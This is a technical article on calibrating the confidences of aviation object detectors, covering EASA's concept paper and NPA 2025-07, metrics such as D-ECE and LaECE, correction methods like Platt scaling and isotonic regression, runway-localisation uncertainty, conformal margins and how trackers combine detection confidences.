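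For some tasks a ranking is enough for people too. A drone operator with 1,000 boxes to inspect from a search at sea can start with the highest confidence and work down. But a ranking isn't enough to decide when to stop. If the last 100 boxes each have a calibrated confidence of 0.02, about two of them contain a vessel, and in a search for survivors it would be wrong to leave them unchecked. If their calibrated confidence is 0.0002, there is only a 2% chance that any of them contains a vessel, and the operator should probably search somewhere else.

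### The demand in the joint report

Cima and colleagues mention in passing, when discussing the display of confidences over the camera image, that the confidences "are required to be calibrated", and refer to an earlier section for details. There they write, more mildly, that calibration "should always be carefully analyzed". They define calibration and name some ways to correct a network, but don't specify how large a calibration error is acceptable. A developer with an expected calibration error of 0.02 and another with an error of 0.1 could both say they had followed that section.

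The requirement has no legal force. According to the disclaimer, nothing in the joint report "shall constitute any binding advice" or create expectations about future certification. The requirement is better read as an engineering argument that specialists at EASA and Daedalean accepted, so its weight depends on how good the reasons are.

### EASA's concept paper

EASA's own guidance has more influence on developers. The final Issue 2 of its concept paper (EASA, 2024), published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (Level 2). EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and following it does not guarantee approval. The guidance is generally optional, but EASA can make its objectives binding on a particular applicant, for example through a Certification Review Item, a document used to settle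 an open question in a certification project. In its AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that existing rules don't cover.

How much explanation EASA expects the system to give its user depends on the level. Each level has two sublevels.

| Level | Relationship with the user | EASA's example | Guidance on explanations for the user |
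|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Augments what the person can do, without changing how they work | Enhanced visual traffic detection in the cockpit | Existing rules only |
| 1B | Assists the person's decisions | An assistant that proposes the best diversion | New objectives |
| 2A | Cooperates on tasks divided in advance | An assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | New and adapted objectives |
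| 2B | Collaborates and shares strategies | A virtual co-pilot | New and adapted objectives |
| 3A | Operates independently, and a person can override it when needed | Drones supervised by one person on the ground | Further guidance to follow |
| 3B | Has no user | Fully autonomous flight | None needed |

Traffic detection is EASA's example of Level 1A. EASA expects a pilot to use such a system much like existing equipment, so the existing rules for cockpit design are enough. For large aeroplanes, the main one is CS 25.1302, which aims to prevent crew errors caused by poor design and to help crews manage the errors they still make.

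Cima and colleagues treat a displayed confidence as an explanation that helps the pilot decide how much to trust an output. Under Issue 2, the developer of a Level 1A traffic detector doesn't have to provide such an explanation and could leave the confidences off the display. This weakens the joint report's case for displaying them. But a different design might change the classification. A number that a pilot uses to choose between looking and turning comes close to assisting a decision, and a system that recommended the turn would presumably belong to Level 1B.

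From Level 1B up, EASA wants explanations to be clear, unambiguous, and relevant enough for the user to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. They should also be suitably detailed and timed. EASA also asks the developer, in objective EXP-17, to ensure that each explanation is valid. If a confidence counts as an explanation, this comes close to a calibration requirement, since a displayed confidence of 0.9 is hard to call valid if such detections are right only six times in ten. EASA doesn't draw that conclusion in the objective itself, and a developer could argue that the confidence is part of the output rather than an explanation of it.

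Two further objectives concern reliability information more directly. EASA wants systems to monitor whether the input stays within acceptable limits and whether the confidence in the output is at the expected level. Under EXP-18, the user's training and instructions should include procedures for handling the monitoring results. Under EXP-19, the user should be told about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. Neither objective specifies how accurate the confidence must be. A monitor that only warns when confidences are unusually low could work with an uncalibrated score, as long as its designer knows the score's usual range.

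EASA also recommends concise explanations when time is short, and it says that a user in a time-critical situation neither needs nor would benefit from an explanation in real time. A traffic conflict can be such a situation. A single number is about as concise as an explanation can be, but a pilot with ten seconds to avoid a collision may still be better off with only a marker and a direction.

### Uncertainty in the safety assessment

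Issue 2 is stricter about uncertainty in the safety assessment, which EASA expects for every AI-based system, including those at Level 1A. Developers should list the sources of uncertainty and sort them into noise and lack of knowledge. Good training data and testing should deal with lack of knowledge. Developers should reduce noise as far as practical and account for any that remains "in a way that does not compromise safety". EASA compares this to how analysts already handle hardware, whose failure rates are often known only roughly.

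A developer could probably meet these objectives with measured error rates alone, without calibrating confidences. But if the system displays the confidence, or a tracker or monitor uses it, a wrong confidence is itself a source of error that the assessment should include.

For now EASA also limits how critical a machine-learning component can be. Aviation assigns development assurance levels from A, the strictest, to E, and EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts are all at level C or lower. Developers usually have to meet level B where a failure could be hazardous, and Cima and colleagues rate misleading tracks as hazardous when another aircraft is on a collision course. The limit doesn't necessarily rule out their detector, because a system's architecture can assign part of the responsibility to other components. But it makes it difficult for a developer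 to base the whole safety case on the network and its confidences. Cima and colleagues omit their own assignment of levels from the public version.

Another objective could make calibration easier to check. EASA asks developers to provide a way to record enough operational data to detect deviations from expected behaviour and follow long-term trends. If the recordings include the confidences, and someone later establishes which detections were real, engineers could draw a reliability diagram from ordinary flights instead of test flights. This would test the displayed number better than any data set collected during development, although it would still miss aircraft that neither the system nor the crew noticed.

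### The AI Act and NPA 2025-07

The next step is to turn the guidance into rules. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2, including that users be informed about a system's accuracy and that people be able to oversee it. These requirements apply to aviation indirectly. EASA (2026) explains that Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and that authorities have to apply the act consistently with existing safety rules and certification processes. An accuracy figure for a whole system gives users much less information than a calibrated confidence for each output.

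EASA began the work under the title RMT.0742. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts, with Issue 2 of the concept paper as the basis. EASA is first to draft a general framework, and then generic ways of complying with it. It is then to adapt the rules for the areas of aviation named in Article 108, and finally those for other areas such as aerodromes. The list of rules to amend has 17 entries, from the airworthiness of new aircraft to ground handling.

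On 10 November 2025 EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to Section 2 of Chapter III. The public consultation was to last three months, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article on the proposal, EASA named "uncertainty in outcomes" among the problems the proposals address, along with unintended behaviour, changes in performance over time and inputs outside the intended conditions. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. EASA also wants operators to understand a system's limitations so they can intervene safely. These statements fit well with calibrated confidences, but EASA didn't mention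 calibration or a tolerance for it.

EASA's proposal would help keep detectors calibrated by not allowing certified systems to keep learning in operation. Developers could retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled process. A network that stays the same between updates gives the same confidence for the same image, so a calibration test remains valid as long as the operating conditions don't change.

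The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that reliable outputs are not enough. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers. Calibration would not meet the demand for understandable systems, because a pilot can't tell from a calibrated confidence of 0.9 why the network mistook a patch of cloud for an aeroplane. It fits the demand for human decision-makers better, since it leaves the decision to the pilot.

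Even if the EU adopts the specifications in NPA 2025-07, they will not settle what a traffic detector needs to be certified. EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would link the general framework to the existing aviation regulations. Until then, a developer has to negotiate the requirements project by project, starting from Issue 2.

### 2026 and the United States

AIN and Halldale, in *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, both expected the second proposal in 2026. It doesn't seem to have appeared by early September. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* lists NPA 2026-01, which covers aerodromes, and EASA's *NPA 2026-02* (2026) covers noise and emissions standards. EASA's paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September lists its recent work on AI, including NPA 2025-07 but no successor.

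The list does include a new draft of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, from 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. The draft adds techniques such as reinforcement learning. It also adds Level 3, which covers the fully autonomous use of traffic detection described in the joint report. In that case, no pilot is there to interpret a doubtful confidence, so the software has to include the cost rule.

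In the conference paper EASA also argued that the effort spent on assurance should depend on the safety risk and on "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". The system needs less assurance if pilots check every marker by eye. But if a displayed confidence of 0.95 leads pilots to skip the check, they are relying on the system more, and the developer should have to provide stronger evidence that 0.95 is right. EASA mentions the opposite risk as well, that people may trust a system's outputs too little.

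Halldale reports that the FAA sat in the rulemaking group that helped to develop Europe's NPA 2025-07, together with companies including Boeing, Thales and Amazon. But the FAA and EASA were still developing different policies and verification methods in 2025, so a company such as Avidyne, which applied first to the FAA, can't assume that evidence of calibration prepared for one authority will satisfy the other.

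An industry standard could narrow the gap. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have a joint working group on machine learning, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. The group was still preparing its standard in March 2024. Authorities often rely on such standards for practical detail that regulations leave out, and EASA planned to draw partly on the group's work to complete its own list of acceptable methods. The standard would be a sensible place to specify what the joint report leaves open: which statement a confidence refers to, in which conditions developers must test it, and how large a calibration error they may accept.

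## Calibrating an object detector and checking the result

When a classifier labels a photograph "helicopter", the label is either right or wrong. A detector also has to place a box around the helicopter, and the box rarely fits perfectly. Before measuring calibration, an engineer therefore has to decide how closely the box must fit for a detection to count as correct. That decision can change whether the same confidences count as well calibrated.

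### Correct at one overlap and wrong at another

The usual measure of fit is the overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an aircraft fills a box 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 8 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 640 pixels and together cover 960, so the IoU is 0.67. Most tests require at least 0.5, so this detection would pass, but a test that requires 0.75 would count it as a false alarm even though there is an aircraft in the box.

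Now take an invented set of 1,000 detections that all have a confidence of 0.8.

| Overlap with the true box | Detections | Share correct if this overlap is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 560 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 240 | 0.80 |
| Above 0 but below 0.5 | 120 | 0.92 |
| No aircraft there | 80 | |

The detector is calibrated when a detection must reach an IoU of 0.5 to count as correct, badly overconfident when it must reach 0.75, and underconfident when any overlap with a real aircraft is enough. The loosest rule is probably the most relevant for a pilot deciding whether to look out, since a badly placed box still points to roughly the right part of the sky. A tracker that computes a position from the box needs a stricter rule.

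A fixed overlap is also much harder to reach for small objects. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied a detector of people in infrared images from drones, where a person covers 0.09% of the image on average. A box that is 2 pixels off horizontally and 1 pixel off vertically has an IoU of 0.87 for a person measuring 32 by 96 pixels, but only 0.30 for one measuring 4 by 12. Their alternative measure depends mainly on the distance between the box centres and gives about 0.87 in both cases. It accepted 83.8% of the detections that had an IoU below 0.5 and no other person nearby to confuse the match.

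A detector may also look overconfident at long range because its boxes are a pixel or two off, even if nearly all of them contain an aircraft. Lowering those confidences would make the detector worse for a pilot, who benefits most from early warnings.

Processing after the network also affects calibration. A detector often produces several overlapping boxes for one object, and software keeps the most confident and deletes the rest. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that its example Faster R-CNN was underconfident about objects before this post-processing and overconfident after it. Engineers should therefore test the final confidences that the tracker or pilot will receive.

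### D-ECE and LaECE

The detection calibration error, D-ECE, adapts the ordinary ECE to detectors. In its simplest form, it uses the same formula and counts a detection as correct if its category is right and its IoU reaches a chosen threshold. The 1,000 detections above have a D-ECE of 0 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.24 at a threshold of 0.75, so a D-ECE is hard to interpret without its IoU threshold.

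*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced a calibration measure that sorts detections by the position and size of the box as well as by confidence. This can expose a detector that is overconfident in one part of the image and underconfident in another. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that calibration is generally worse at the edges of the image than in the middle. The edges matter for traffic detection because an aircraft converging from the side may first appear there. But the number of bins grows quickly. Ten bins each for confidence, horizontal position and vertical position make 1,000 in total, and adding ten each for width and height makes 100,000, most of which would be empty in any realistic test.

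D-ECE ignores how well a box fits once it has passed the overlap test. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (2023), proposed a localisation-aware error, LaECE, to include the fit. For each category they compute

LaECE = sum over all bins of (detections in the bin ÷ all detections) × |share correct × average IoU of the correct detections − average confidence|

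and then average over the categories. Suppose the 800 correct detections in the example have an average IoU of 0.8. The target is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the gap is 0.16, though the D-ECE is 0.

The drawback is that when a detector has a LaECE of 0, its confidences are no longer probabilities. A confidence of 0.64 could mean that one detection in five is false and the rest fit fairly well, or that every detection is real but the boxes fit loosely. These cases are very different for a pilot deciding whether to turn.

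LaECE also sets the ideal confidence to 0 for a box just below the required overlap, as if there were no object. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, give the example of a car whose box has an IoU of 0.48 when the required IoU is 0.5. Their version, LaECE0, drops the cut-off and compares the confidence with the IoU itself, so the ideal confidence for that box is 0.48.

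Neither D-ECE nor LaECE counts missed objects. A detector that reports only one aircraft in ten can have an error of 0 on either measure if the confidences it does report are right. Both measures also depend on which detections the engineer includes. Oksuz and colleagues showed this by adding dummy detections with a confidence of 0 to a detector's output, which lowered its LaECE without making the output more useful. Real detectors also produce many low-confidence detections. One that they tested returned an average of 86.4 detections per image, while the images contained an average of 7.3 objects.

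Applying a detection threshold before measuring the error removes most of this dilution, but the choice of threshold can change how detectors rank. In Kuzucu and colleagues' comparison, one detector had the worst D-ECE at the customary threshold of 0.30 and the best at 0.70. An engineer should therefore measure the error on the detections that the finished system would report.

For traffic, it seems best to use D-ECE with a loose overlap threshold, so that the confidence remains the probability that an aircraft is there, and to report the fit of the box separately. Combining the two into one number saves display space, but a pilot can't separate them.

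### Three ways to correct the confidences

An engineer can correct a trained detector's confidences without retraining it. The methods all use detections already known to be right or wrong, and replace each confidence with one that better matches how often detections with that confidence are correct. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) divides these methods into scaling methods, which calculate the new confidence with a formula, and binning methods, which group detections by confidence and use the share that were correct in each group.

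Temperature scaling is the simplest scaling method.

1. Convert each confidence p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and take the logarithm.
2. Divide by one number T, the temperature, which is the same for all detections.
3. Convert the result back into a probability.

A confidence of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. With T = 2, those odds become 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75. The engineer chooses the T that makes the known outcomes most likely. In a classifier with several classes, the engineer divides the raw scores by T before the softmax. Doubling the scores, as in the earlier example, is therefore the same as setting T to 0.5.

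Platt scaling adds a shift. With σ for the function that turns log odds back into a probability, the formula is

new confidence = σ(a × log odds + b)

Temperature scaling is the special case where a is 1/T and b is 0.

Isotonic regression adjusts confidences without assuming a fixed formula. The engineer sorts the detections by confidence, groups those with similar confidence, and replaces each confidence with the share of detections in its group that are correct. If a group has a lower share correct than the group before it, the engineer merges the two and uses their combined share. This repeats until the share correct never falls as confidence rises.

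The table applies all three to an invented set of 400 detections, with 100 at each of four confidences.

| Original confidence | Share real | Temperature scaling (T = 4.7) | Platt scaling (a = 0.95, b = −1.14) | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.475 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.475 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
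| Average gap | 0.25 before correction | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Platt scaling first converts a confidence of 0.9 to log odds of 2.20. Multiplying by 0.95 gives 2.09, and subtracting 1.14 leaves 0.95. The odds are then about 2.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.72.

Temperature scaling does badly here because it can't move a confidence across 0.5. Odds above 1 to 1 stay above 1 to 1 at any temperature, so it can't lower the group at 0.6 to 0.30. This limit matters for detectors because their confidences often concern a single yes-or-no question. On road scenes, Kuzucu and colleagues measured a LaECE0 of 0.203 for an uncorrected detector and 0.209 after plain temperature scaling. Fitting each category separately, and only on detections above a threshold, reduced the LaECE0 to 0.127. Adding the shift, which turns the method into Platt scaling, reduced it to 0.096.

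Isotonic regression comes closest in the table, but part of that advantage isn't real, because the method reproduces the shares in this sample, including the dip between 0.7 and 0.8, which could easily be chance. It can also produce false certainty. If the 20 most confident detections in the sample are all real, they all get a confidence of exactly 1, although 20 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. A tracker that treated a confidence of 1 as certainty would never drop the track. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested the methods on classifiers for 15 data sets, none of which involved object detection. By its measure of dangerous overconfidence, 6 of the classifiers were risky before correction, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling. A developer could cap the corrected values, for example at 0.99, unless there is enough data to support a higher value.

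If the real distortion doesn't follow the curve that Platt scaling fits, more data won't make the result calibrated. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) shows this with a constructed example. Whichever method the engineer uses, the corrected confidences keep their original order, apart from ties.

Developers can also build calibration into training by penalizing confidences that don't match the outcomes, but this has not clearly worked better. In Kuzucu and colleagues' tests, the best such method reduced the D-ECE of a transformer-based detector from 0.128 to 0.087, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.009. A penalty that uses the wrong definition of correctness can make calibration worse. Zhang and Su found that a penalty based on IoU made their drone detector's confidences match the actual overlap less well than no penalty, because it lowered the confidences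 of small, slightly misplaced boxes.

The correction has to be fitted to the measure that the user needs. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to minimise D-ECE, the LaECE rose from 0.132 to 0.163. When they fitted it to minimise LaECE, that error fell to 0.115, but the D-ECE stayed at 0.110. The developer of a traffic detector therefore has to choose before fitting whether a confidence of 0.8 is the probability of an aircraft or a score for the whole detection.

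### Held-out data and the threshold

The engineer must fit the correction on images that were not used for training. A detector usually does better on images it was trained on, so a correction fitted to them leaves it overconfident on new ones. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) notes this problem in its own results, some of which relied on training data. The engineer then needs a third set of images to check the corrected confidences, because the small gaps in the last row of the table come from the same detections that determined the correction.

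For aircraft, all images from the same flight should go into the same set. Successive images of an encounter are nearly identical, so using some for fitting and others for checking would make the calibration look better than it is. The sample also has to be fairly large. Even with 1,600 independent detections in a group, 75% of them real, the 95% interval for the true share is 73% to 77%.

The held-out images must also resemble the images the detector will process in service. Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression to correct one detector's confidences. When they fitted the correction on images from the same collection as the test images, the D-ECE fell from 0.128 to 0.013. Fitting it on another collection of everyday scenes instead raised the D-ECE to 0.142, which is worse than with no correction. This suggests that a correction fitted for an aircraft in one region or with one camera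 needs a new test before use with another.

Applying the threshold before or after the correction changes which detections the pilot sees. A threshold of 0.5 on the original confidences keeps all 400 detections in the table, 200 of them real. The same threshold after Platt scaling keeps only the groups at 0.8 and 0.9, which contain 120 of the 200 real aircraft, and discards the other 80. To keep all 400 detections, the engineer would have to lower the threshold to 0.24, the corrected value of 0.5.

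A threshold is easier to justify after the correction, because it then applies to a probability and can be based on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Applying a threshold before the correction can permanently discard real objects. In the earlier example, where candidates scored at 0.03 were real 30% of the time, an early cut at 0.1 would remove them before the correction could raise their scores.

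But an early threshold is also useful, because without one, thousands of low-confidence candidates can dominate the fit and leave the curve inaccurate at the confidences that matter. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore use two thresholds, one to select the detections for the correction and another for the final output. For a traffic detector, the early threshold should probably be very low.

### How well calibrated detectors are

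A detector's confidences can be far off before correction. In 2023, Oksuz and colleagues tested four detectors of everyday objects on 45,000 images from a different collection than the training images. The detectors' calibration error (LaECE) ranged from 0.157 to 0.433, with Faster R-CNN the worst. A straight-line correction lowered Faster R-CNN's error to 0.177 but slightly raised the best detector's, from 0.157 to 0.168. On road scenes, the same correction lowered Faster R-CNN's error from 0.265 to 0.098.

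A year later, Kuzucu and colleagues corrected 14 detectors, this time using held-out images from the same collection as the test images. Isotonic regression reduced the detectors' LaECE0 from 0.106–0.344 to 0.067–0.089. Before correction, the most accurate detectors were not always the best calibrated, but afterwards the differences in calibration were small. However, individual errors can be large even when the average over all detections is small. For one of the best detectors, the corrected confidence still differed from the actual IoU by 0.193 on average.

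One detector was also tested under changed conditions. The last column gives a combined measure of false alarms, misses and poor fit, where lower is better.

| Test images | LaECE0 before correction | LaECE0 after isotonic regression | Detection error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, same collection | 0.127 | 0.077 | 0.572 |
| The same, with blur, noise and similar damage | 0.146 | 0.107 | 0.715 |
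| Everyday objects, another collection | 0.164 | 0.172 | 0.720 |
| Road scenes, same collection | 0.203 | 0.090 | 0.568 |
| The same, with blur, noise and similar damage | 0.214 | 0.164 | 0.805 |
| Road scenes with simulated fog | 0.185 | 0.100 | 0.695 |

The correction still worked quite well in simulated fog, although the detector itself got much worse. On road scenes with blur and noise, the correction lost over half of its benefit. On another collection of images, it made calibration slightly worse. That collection differed in its cameras, places and choice of subjects, so the result doesn't show which difference was responsible.

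The background alone can change a detector's confidence in an object. Zhang and Su cut people out of low-contrast infrared images and pasted them into images with more contrast. The detector's confidence was on average 0.15 higher than when they pasted the people into other low-contrast images, and it fell by 0.11 in the reverse experiment. An aircraft might likewise get different confidences against open sky and against a city, even if its pixels are the same.

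The low ECE that Mahin and colleagues measured for YOLO detectors in bad weather also needs careful interpretation, because each figure combines four categories of object. In rain, only 200 of the 9,776 labelled objects were buses. For YOLO11m, the newest of their three YOLO models, the share of bus detections that were correct fell from 0.67 in clear weather to 0.39 in rain, while overall ECE improved from 0.021 to 0.016. The bus confidences may have fallen too, which would have kept them calibrated, but with so few buses the combined ECE would be low either way. If most of the objects a traffic detector sees are aeroplanes, a low combined ECE could similarly mask poor calibration for drones.

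*Generalization Under Scrutiny* points out that confidences are hard to correct after such a change without labelled images from the new conditions, because the usual corrections assume held-out data from those conditions. A developer can collect labelled images from flights in haze in advance, but not from every condition a fleet will meet.

None of these studies tested a detector of airborne traffic. The closest is the drone detector, which detected people on the ground from a height of 60 to 130 metres. Its confidences differed from the actual overlap by 0.065 to 0.069 on average, but that average would be higher without the many faint false candidates it includes. Manufacturers may have better figures for their own traffic detectors. Without them, pilots and operators would be unwise to assume that detections shown in a cockpit with a confidence of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten.

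### The position of a runway

Landing guidance depends on knowing exactly where the runway is, but a detection confidence doesn't measure how accurately the runway has been located. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) built a network that gives a separate uncertainty for the position of each runway corner (*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*).

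The study used LARD, a public set of runway images from landing approaches, with 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. A simulated detection step first cropped each image to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway. Each network then predicted a horizontal and a vertical position for each of the runway's four corners, each with a standard deviation. Training penalised large errors, more heavily when the predicted standard deviation was small, and also penalised standard deviations that were larger than necessary. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network, and a typical standard deviation was about 1 pixel.

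Position estimates are calibrated if the intervals at every confidence level contain the true corner as often as stated. The intervals were slightly too narrow, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing the standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use.

They then use these uncertainties to check whether the four corners are consistent with each other. The method comes from satellite navigation, where a receiver compares its signals to find a faulty one.

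1. The four corners provide eight measured coordinates. The runway's real dimensions are known.
2. Software computes the aircraft position and orientation that fit the coordinates best. This involves six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation.
3. From there, it calculates where the corners should appear in the image and compares this with the network's predictions.
4. It divides each difference by the stated standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. A large total triggers an alert.

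Eight coordinates and six unknowns leave only two independent comparisons. If the uncertainties are right, the total exceeds a limit x with probability e^(−x/2), so a limit of 13.8 gives one false alert per 1,000 images. If the standard deviations are too small by a factor of 1.2, every total grows by a factor of 1.44, and the rate rises to about 8 per 1,000. At 30 images a second, that is a false alert about every 4 seconds instead of every 33. A fairly small calibration error can therefore make the check unusable, and standard deviations that are too large would make it miss real faults.

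Valentin and colleagues tested the check by simulating a network that misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 metres. The totals for these cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. But this fault is large and easy to detect, because no aircraft position fits a runway of the wrong length. If all four corners shift together, another aircraft position may fit them perfectly, and the check will then miss the error. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for further validation on real images. The check also requires the object's dimensions, so it can't simply be applied to an unknown aircraft.

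### Runway boxes with a guarantee

Conformal prediction makes fewer assumptions about how errors are distributed. It widens each prediction by a margin based on past errors, so that the widened prediction contains the true value at least a chosen share of the time. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the boxes drawn around detected runways, because later steps in a landing system need the whole runway inside the box to find the runway's corners.

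Two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, were trained on 11,546 synthetic images from LARD. The test set had 2,315 images, some of them real. It seems that 80% of these were used to set a margin for each side of the box and 20% to check the result.

1. Match each predicted box to the true runway and measure how far the true edge lies outside the predicted one.
2. Divide the permitted failure rate by four, since a failure on any side is enough to cut off part of the runway. They allowed 30%, which leaves 7.5% for each side.
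3. Sort the errors and take the one that leaves only this share above it. With 99 boxes, it would be the 93rd smallest.
4. Move that side of every new box outwards by this amount.

They tried margins as a fixed number of pixels and as a percentage of the box size.

| Detector and margin | Runways fully inside the box (target 70%) | Average growth in side length | Average margin per side |
|---|---|---|---|
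| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 16% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5, percentage | 75.9% | 13% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 13% | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6, percentage | 73.9% | 11% | 9.9 pixels |

All four exceeded the target, probably because dividing the failure rate by four is conservative. The growth figures are square roots of the ratio of areas, so the area of the boxes grew by roughly 23% to 35%.

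The original boxes from both detectors scored about 97% or 98% on the usual measure, average precision at an IoU of 0.5. When Zouzou and colleagues also required the box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to about 1%. A box can overlap the runway almost perfectly and still cut a few pixels off one end. Adding the margins raised the scores to between 53% and 57%.

The guarantee assumes that the new images and those used to set the margins are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Images from a single approach violate this assumption because each closely resembles the one before. An unfamiliar airport, a different camera or a hazy day can violate it too, and then the 70% guarantee no longer holds. Even when the assumption is true, the guarantee is an average, so boxes that do well on clear approaches and badly on hazy ones can still meet the target.

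The margin also covers only boxes that match a real runway. It doesn't help if the detector misses the runway or draws a box around a motorway. And because the margin is the same for every image, it can't show the pilot that one box is less certain than another. The corner uncertainties in Valentin and colleagues' system do vary from image to image, but the network has to estimate them correctly.

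A landing system would need far more than 70%. With this method, the margin for a failure rate of α is defined only with at least 4/α − 1 matched boxes. That is 399 boxes for a rate of 1% and 39,999 for 1 in 10,000. The margins would then depend on the largest errors in the sample, so the boxes could become too large for the system to find the corners precisely.

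## From single detections to the confidence of a track

The share of tracks a pilot sees at 0.9 that are real depends on how the tracker groups detections, how it combines their confidences, and which tracks it leaves off the display. So even if the detector is perfectly calibrated on single images, that share may not be nine in ten.

### The life of a track

Cima and colleagues describe the tracker as a state machine, a program that moves each track between a few defined states.

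1. **Tentative.** A detection that fits no current track starts a new one, which stays off the display.
2. **Confirmed.** Once the track has enough support, the tracker adds it to the output.
3. **Associated.** When a new detection matches the track, the tracker attaches it and updates the position.
4. **Extrapolated.** Without a new detection, the tracker can predict the position from earlier ones, using a model of how the target moves.
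5. **Deleted.** The tracker drops tentative tracks that never get enough support and confirmed tracks that no longer receive detections.

Association can match a detection to the wrong track when two objects are close together. In the simplest method, described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the tracker ignores detections too far from a track's predicted position, then chooses the pairing of tracks and detections with the smallest total distance. If the pairing is wrong, a track gets the confidence of another object's detection. A probabilistic tracker instead updates each track with all nearby detections, weighted by how likely each is to belong to it, and allows for the possibility that none does. A detection with confidence 0.9 but only a 60% chance of belonging to a track should then count for less than one with the same confidence that certainly belongs to it.

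The public version of the joint report omits the section on integrating the tracker. It doesn't specify how much support a track needs, or whether the tracker uses the confidences to measure that support. The calculations below therefore show how a tracker can combine confidences, but Daedalean's tracker may work differently.

### Combining confidences by multiplying odds

Suppose three successive images each give a detection of the same object at a calibrated confidence of 0.7, and half of all candidates are real. Averaging the confidences gives 0.7, which ignores the added evidence from the second and third detections. Because all three show the same object, they must be either all right or all wrong. Calculating the chance that at least one is right as 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 is therefore also a mistake, since it includes cases in which only some are right.

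Only two cases remain, in which the three detections are either all right or all wrong. If the errors are independent, the odds of all right to all wrong are 0.7³ to 0.3³, or 0.343 to 0.027. That is about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.93. Cubing the odds of 7 to 3 for a single detection gives the same answer.

When the share of real candidates isn't one half, the rule needs a correction:

new odds = old odds × odds of the new detection ÷ base odds

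The base odds are the odds that a candidate is real before anyone looks at its confidence. A calibrated confidence already includes them, so a tracker has to divide by them to avoid counting them again with every image. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* derives a rule of this form for road traffic and uses the share of correct detections in a test as the base rate.

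| Share of candidates that are real | One detection at 0.7 | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The last row follows from the rule, although it looks wrong. Where 80% of candidates are real, a confidence of 0.7 is below average, so each further detection at 0.7 is mild evidence that the object is not real. A tracker that uses the wrong base rate can therefore move the confidence in the wrong direction.

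Multiplication also magnifies calibration errors. If the base odds are even and only 60% of detections scored 0.7 are real, three independent detections with that score justify a probability of 0.77. The tracker calculates 0.93, so an error of 0.10 in each detection becomes an error of 0.16 in the track.

### Errors that repeat

These results depend on the errors being independent from one image to the next. The isolated errors that Cima and colleagues describe fit this assumption, so each new image is a new test and the tracker can multiply the odds. But the assumption fails for the persistent errors they also describe. If three detections all come from the same persistent error source, the second and third add no information, and the probability stays at 0.7.

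In practice, false alarms are probably a mixture of isolated and persistent ones. In an example with 1,000 objects that are each first detected with a confidence of 0.7, 700 are aircraft. In every later image, an aircraft or a persistent false alarm has a 70% chance of being detected again with the same confidence, and an isolated false alarm has a 30% chance. The table gives the share of aircraft among the objects detected in every image so far.

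| False alarms that persist | After 1 image | After 3 images | After 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.9998 |
| Half | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

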